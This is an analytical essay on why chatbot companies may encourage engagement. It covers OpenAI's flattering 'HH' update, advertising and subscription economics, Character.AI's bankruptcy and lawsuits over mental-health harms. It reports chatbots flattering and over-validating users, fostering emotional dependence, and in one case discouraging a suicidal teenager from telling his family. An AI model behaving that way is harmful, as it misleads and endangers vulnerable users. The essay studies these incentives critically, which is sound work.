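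The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour, but none of the tests the company required before a launch measured sycophancy. Users also liked the update in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with everyone else's. Some of the experts who tried it by hand thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called this "the wrong call".

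For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B test were also more likely to return daily to this version, known internally as HH. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. OpenAI doesn't mention HH's return rate in its own account, but it does list usage patterns among the results its A/B tests track.

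OpenAI therefore released HH despite a warning about its design and with evidence that it increased use. That is closer than anything in the experiments to the fourth link in the claim about AI, that companies promote use that harms users. But the company withdrew HH quickly once users began to mock it in public. On Sunday night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. A company that cared only about daily visits might have waited to see whether the complaints passed, though one that feared for its reputation would have acted just as fast.

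The withdrawal was also incomplete. OpenAI restored a version from late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept the March version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the one before.

Usage fees don't explain the release well. In April 2025, ChatGPT had no advertising and didn't charge by the message, so a longer conversation cost OpenAI money whether or not the user subscribed. The company could gain only later, if people who came back more often started or kept paying.

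### What OpenAI measures

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. Some colleagues, who were more accustomed to judging their work by its research value, asked why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

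That August, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people finished what they came to do, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But it acknowledged that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and that it expects those whom ChatGPT helps to "subscribe for the long haul".

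This is roughly what a company that sells flat subscriptions should want. Suppose two subscribers each send 300 messages a month, one in daily visits of ten messages and the other in two very long sessions. The second subscriber costs at least as much to serve, but the first is probably more likely to renew. OpenAI can therefore discourage very long sessions and still want people to form a daily habit.

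OpenAI treats a return visit as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. It often is, but users also returned more to HH. A return rate doesn't show whether people got good advice or flattery. Asking them whether they regret their visits would be a better test.

In August 2025 OpenAI also released GPT-5, a less flattering default model that independent psychiatrists judged better at recognising mental health problems. Some users found it cold. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

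A goal like that makes little sense if the only return is the money that new users immediately bring in. At the free-tier serving costs estimated earlier, a million more people each sending ten messages a day would cost OpenAI about $450,000 a month. To cover that, 22,500 of them would have to take a $20 subscription. The memo's goal, as reported, counted how many people used ChatGPT each day, not how long they stayed.

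To restore warmth, OpenAI let users choose a friendlier personality, but in January 2026 it still announced that it would retire GPT-4o, which it had brought back once after protests. Fortune (2026) reported that users were protesting again, partly because they found the newer GPT-5.2 cold. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day, so OpenAI was risking few customers, though probably some of its most devoted ones.

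### How advertising changes the reward for use

OpenAI introduced advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, which gave it a direct way to earn money from people who pay nothing. It had already published principles promising that advertisers would not influence answers and that it would put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. In the same principles, it wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

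OpenAI's advertising income grew quickly in 2026. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), OpenAI announced on 31 August that advertising had reached an annualised rate of $1 billion, which is revenue from a recent period projected over a year. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*, notes that press reports derived the rate from monthly revenue of about $83 million. In early December, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put the rate at $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, up from $2 billion before the holiday period. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) notes that the shopping holiday may have inflated the latest figure. A full year at that rate would equal about 9% of the $35 billion in revenue that OpenAI projected for 2026.

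Advertising revenue of $1 billion a year is about 8 cents a month for each of a billion weekly users, and $3 billion is 25 cents. If an answer costs 0.15 cents, as in the free-tier example, that pays for about 56 or 167 answers a month, respectively. Advertising may therefore already cover the cost of many occasional users. But these averages include subscribers and people in countries without advertisements.

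Individual conversations can also differ widely from the average. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay OpenAI for clicks or other results, such as sales. Suppose a click earns 50 cents. If one message in 100 about running shoes leads to a click, each such message earns half a cent on average, more than three times the cost of answering it. If only one in 500 does, OpenAI earns 0.1 cents per message and loses money. OpenAI also keeps advertisements away from topics such as mental health, so a long conversation about a user's depression costs it money without earning any from advertisers.

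That makes advertising a weaker motive for encouraging emotional dependence than it first appears. Advertising more directly rewards conversations about things to buy, where a company might be tempted to recommend an advertiser's product. OpenAI's promise to keep answers independent addresses that temptation. An attached user still has some value to advertisers, because someone who confides in ChatGPT may later ask it about shoes.

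Newspapers and commercial television make money by selling their audience's attention to advertisers. ChatGPT's cheap Go plan, which shows advertisements and charges a monthly fee, resembles a newspaper with a cover price. The free tier has no charge that discourages use the way the price of ink discourages printing, so advertising income can grow with use on tiers that charge little or nothing.

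Six months after the first advertisements in ChatGPT, OpenAI gave free users unlimited text chats, as it announced in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). That fits a service that makes money from users' attention. But OpenAI changed the free tier's default model to GPT-5.6 Luna at the same time, and if Luna costs less to run, the company could have afforded unlimited chats without advertising.

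Leisure use is not good evidence of an advertising effect either. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports that about three-quarters of free-tier requests in September were unrelated to work. But OpenAI's data show that the share of work requests across its consumer plans has been falling since July 2024, long before users saw any advertisements.

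### The case for and against an advertising-free chatbot

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of advertisements. In *Claude is a space to think*, it gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertisers would look for the cause, such as stress or habits, while one with advertisers would also consider whether it could sell the user something. Anthropic argues that even advertisements kept separate from the answers give a company a reason to encourage people to spend more time with the assistant and return more often. It also expects such incentives to spread, because advertising money starts to influence product decisions once it is part of revenue targets.

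OpenAI argues that advertising widens access because it pays for people who can't or won't subscribe to use better models with fewer limits. Anthropic accepts that its choice not to run ads has drawbacks, that other companies may reasonably decide differently, and that it may have to reconsider. It offers a free tier and has said it may introduce cheaper plans, but its paying customers have to fund both.

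OpenAI and Anthropic disagree most clearly about return visits. OpenAI counts them as evidence that ChatGPT helps people, whereas Anthropic lists them among the measures that can conflict with helping. Both can be right about different users. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, people could prefer a free service that is somewhat addictive to a harmless one they must pay for, which is an argument for OpenAI's position.

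Anthropic's argument also deserves some skepticism. The company says Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer", but a company gains from longer answers if it sells tokens and from habitual use if it sells subscriptions. Giving up advertising also costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, since Anthropic earns most of its revenue from metered fees, and Anthropic promoted the refusal in a Super Bowl commercial. Still, refusing advertising removes one reason to keep people talking, and breaking such a public promise would be embarrassing.

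### Character.AI, popular and bankrupt

Character.AI attracted heavy engagement but did not prosper, which suggests that engagement alone does not make a chatbot company rich. Its app lets people talk with invented characters, who may act as friends, therapists or romantic partners. It had 20 million monthly users by early 2025. Many used it so much that when the company first limited conversation time for under-18s, in October 2025, it set the limit at two hours a day.

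Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, described its finances in a court declaration. 404 Media reported the figures, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarises them.

| Character.AI | Per month |
|---|---|
| Spending on computing, 2024 | $13.8m |
| Spending on computing, 2025 | $10.0m |
| Spending on computing, January to August 2026 | $7.0m |
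| Subscription revenue, best month | $2.8m |
| Revenue from all sources, best month | $5.3m |

The 2026 figure is a total of $56.1 million divided by eight. The company earned less in its best month than it spent on computing in an average month of its cheapest year. By August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. In the earlier years, the company used some of the computing to develop its own models rather than to run conversations.

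Most of Character.AI's revenue came from a $9.99 monthly subscription, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. At that price, $2.8 million a month equals the fees of about 280,000 subscribers, or 1.4% of 20 million users. Non-subscribers' conversations also added to computing costs, and covering the 2025 computing bill would have taken about a million subscribers, or 5% of users.

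Legal costs contributed to Character.ai's collapse, but according to the company, the business was unsustainable even without them (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). The bankruptcy suggests that people will spend hours with a chatbot they won't pay for. Koebler sees it as an early sign that AI companies in general cannot cover their costs, but Anthropic's margins on tokens suggest otherwise, at least for companies that sell to businesses.

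Character.AI added advertisements in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. It already had a large and devoted audience by then, so neither can explain why it originally built an engaging product. Investors' expectations can explain it. They valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, which was still 33 times its annual revenue two years later. That valuation makes sense only as a bet that the audience will eventually pay.

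### Companion apps that sell extras

In-app purchases are the closest match to ink cartridges. Suppose a company's companion app gives users 20 free messages a day and sells 100 more for $2. If each answer costs 0.15 cents to generate, the company spends 15 cents on the pack and earns $1.85, a margin of more than 90%. A user who has grown fond of one character can't buy its messages from another company. Unlike the seller of a flat subscription, this company earns nearly 2 cents for every extra message it persuades someone to buy, and it can sell the most to people who find it hardest to stop.

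All four links in the claim could hold here at once: the app loses money on free messages, recovers it from high-margin packs, profits from use and has a reason to encourage attachment. But the arithmetic depends on charging for each message and on users who won't accept a substitute, which makes this case very different from most AI products.

The actual apps fit the razor-and-blades model less neatly. Character.AI's total revenue never passed $5.3 million a month, even with in-app purchases. Its older rival Replika earns $24 million to $30 million a year from about 2 million monthly users, according to Sacra. That is $12 to $15 per user, compared with about $1.50 at Character.AI in 2025. Companionship can therefore bring in substantial revenue, but Sacra describes Replika as subscription-only, so its subscribers don't pay more when they talk more.

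Replika has still used something like a hook. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that signs of troubling dependence emerged when Replika began charging for erotic messages. Distressed users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal thoughts. They were hurt by losing something they had come to rely on, which is closer to the theory of lock-in than to overuse.

Replika then used OpenAI's models through the API. OpenAI's staff argued over whether to allow it. Some feared emotional manipulation, while others thought adults should decide for themselves. The two companies eventually parted, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for adult content. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, later told the reporters that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI therefore knew about the risk of dependence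 years before HH, but the episode also shows that a company can turn away metered revenue.

### What the lawsuits allege

Families sued Character.AI over harm to children, including the suicides of teenagers. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the company settled several of these suits in 2026, so no court ruled on them. In a separate complaint, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) alleges that the app encourages suicide, self-injury and isolation and exposes minors to sexual content. Under legal pressure, Character.AI stopped under-18s from chatting with its characters in November 2025, giving up some of its most engaged users.

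OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits by November 2025. In one, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide that April, sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. In response, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations and promised to make ChatGPT more supportive in a crisis. It later said it had made the safeguards more reliable.

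The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI found in its own analysis that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment. Out of 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Many of them might have been ill without ChatGPT, so measuring how many it harmed would require a comparison with similar people who didn't use it.

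These cases are better evidence about whether chatbots cause harm than about why companies design them as they do. An allegation that a chatbot deepened someone's illness could be true even if the company lost money on every message. But lawsuits do change how profitable a design is. If a design earns an extra $2 million a year and brings a 10% chance of a $50 million judgment, it loses $3 million on average.

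### Rival explanations for engagement targets

OpenAI had engagement targets in 2025, but its reasons for them are unclear. Advertising can't have been the immediate reason for HH, which came nearly ten months before the first advertisement. It might have been a longer-term reason, since a company needs an audience before it can sell advertising. The influence of advertising should be clearest from 2026 onwards, and only on the Free and Go tiers.

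Subscription renewals fit the evidence better. They explain why OpenAI tracked return visits instead of hours, and the company connects return visits with long-term subscriptions. They don't explain as well why it would want more daily users, including the many who will never subscribe.

The need to show investors growth fills that gap. The Decoder attributes OpenAI's approach largely to the revenue growth it needs to justify a valuation of about $500 billion. By August 2026 the valuation was $852 billion and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors who expect free users to become valuable will pay for them in advance, as Character.AI's investors did. But in his message Turley blamed competition, and a company may fear losing users to Google even if it has no plans to raise money.

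Conversations are also data, which companies can use to improve models or sell along with a business. Character.AI's bankruptcy sale is a rare example with a known price. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, describes an opening bid of $10 million that depended on a court order to transfer users' chats. The same bidder, Smirks and Pangs, won the auction in December with an offer of over $32 million, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The offer included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

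The sale still needs court approval, with a hearing set for 7 and 8 December, and excludes the accounts of under-18s. State attorneys general count about 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them minors'. The winning bid comes to about $1.70 per adult American account, and covers the brand, the app and the models as well as the chats. The company says the buyer wants to run the platform, not trade in data. The sum hardly suggests that stored conversations alone would justify years of losses, although a bankrupt company facing legal objections won't get a good price. The conversations may be worth more to a company that is training its own models.

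Training on approval doesn't require a commercial motive. HH flattered people because its training rewarded answers they liked, much as the platform in Kleinberg and colleagues' model drifts towards compulsive content while trying to please its users. This explains how the flattery arose, but not why OpenAI released HH after seeing both a warning from its staff and a favourable A/B test.

Razor-and-blades pricing explains the least here because it depends on selling refills. Subscribers who chatted longer with HH bought nothing extra, and OpenAI's reported target counted people, many of whom paid nothing.

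| Explanation | What internal records would contain if it were right |
|---|---|
| Refills or metered fees | Forecasts of credits or tokens sold for each additional session |
| Advertising | Tests of how the chatbot's behaviour affects clicks, and usage goals for the Free and Go tiers only |
| Renewals | Return targets derived from predicted sign-ups and cancellations |
| Growth for investors | Targets timed to fundraising that count people unlikely ever to pay |
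| User data | Estimates of how much extra conversations improve a model |
| Training on approval | Flattery that rises with the weight on ratings, whatever the usage goals |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, so the most informative records would be of decisions in which they conflicted, such as whether to release a version that increased daily visits but reduced subscriptions. The versions a company rejected matter as much as those it released. OpenAI's engineers made many candidates for the April update, and if managers had turned down several that were even more engaging, the release of HH would look more like a misjudgment than a policy. Records of staff bonuses would also help, since a manager whose pay depends on daily users has a reason to increase their number whatever the company's public principles.

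Outsiders could test the advertising explanation without internal records. Free ChatGPT users can turn off advertisements if they accept fewer messages, so researchers could open matched accounts, turn advertisements off in half of them and send the same prompts to all. If the accounts with advertisements got more follow-up questions, more flattery or more suggestions of things to buy, OpenAI would have to explain the difference.
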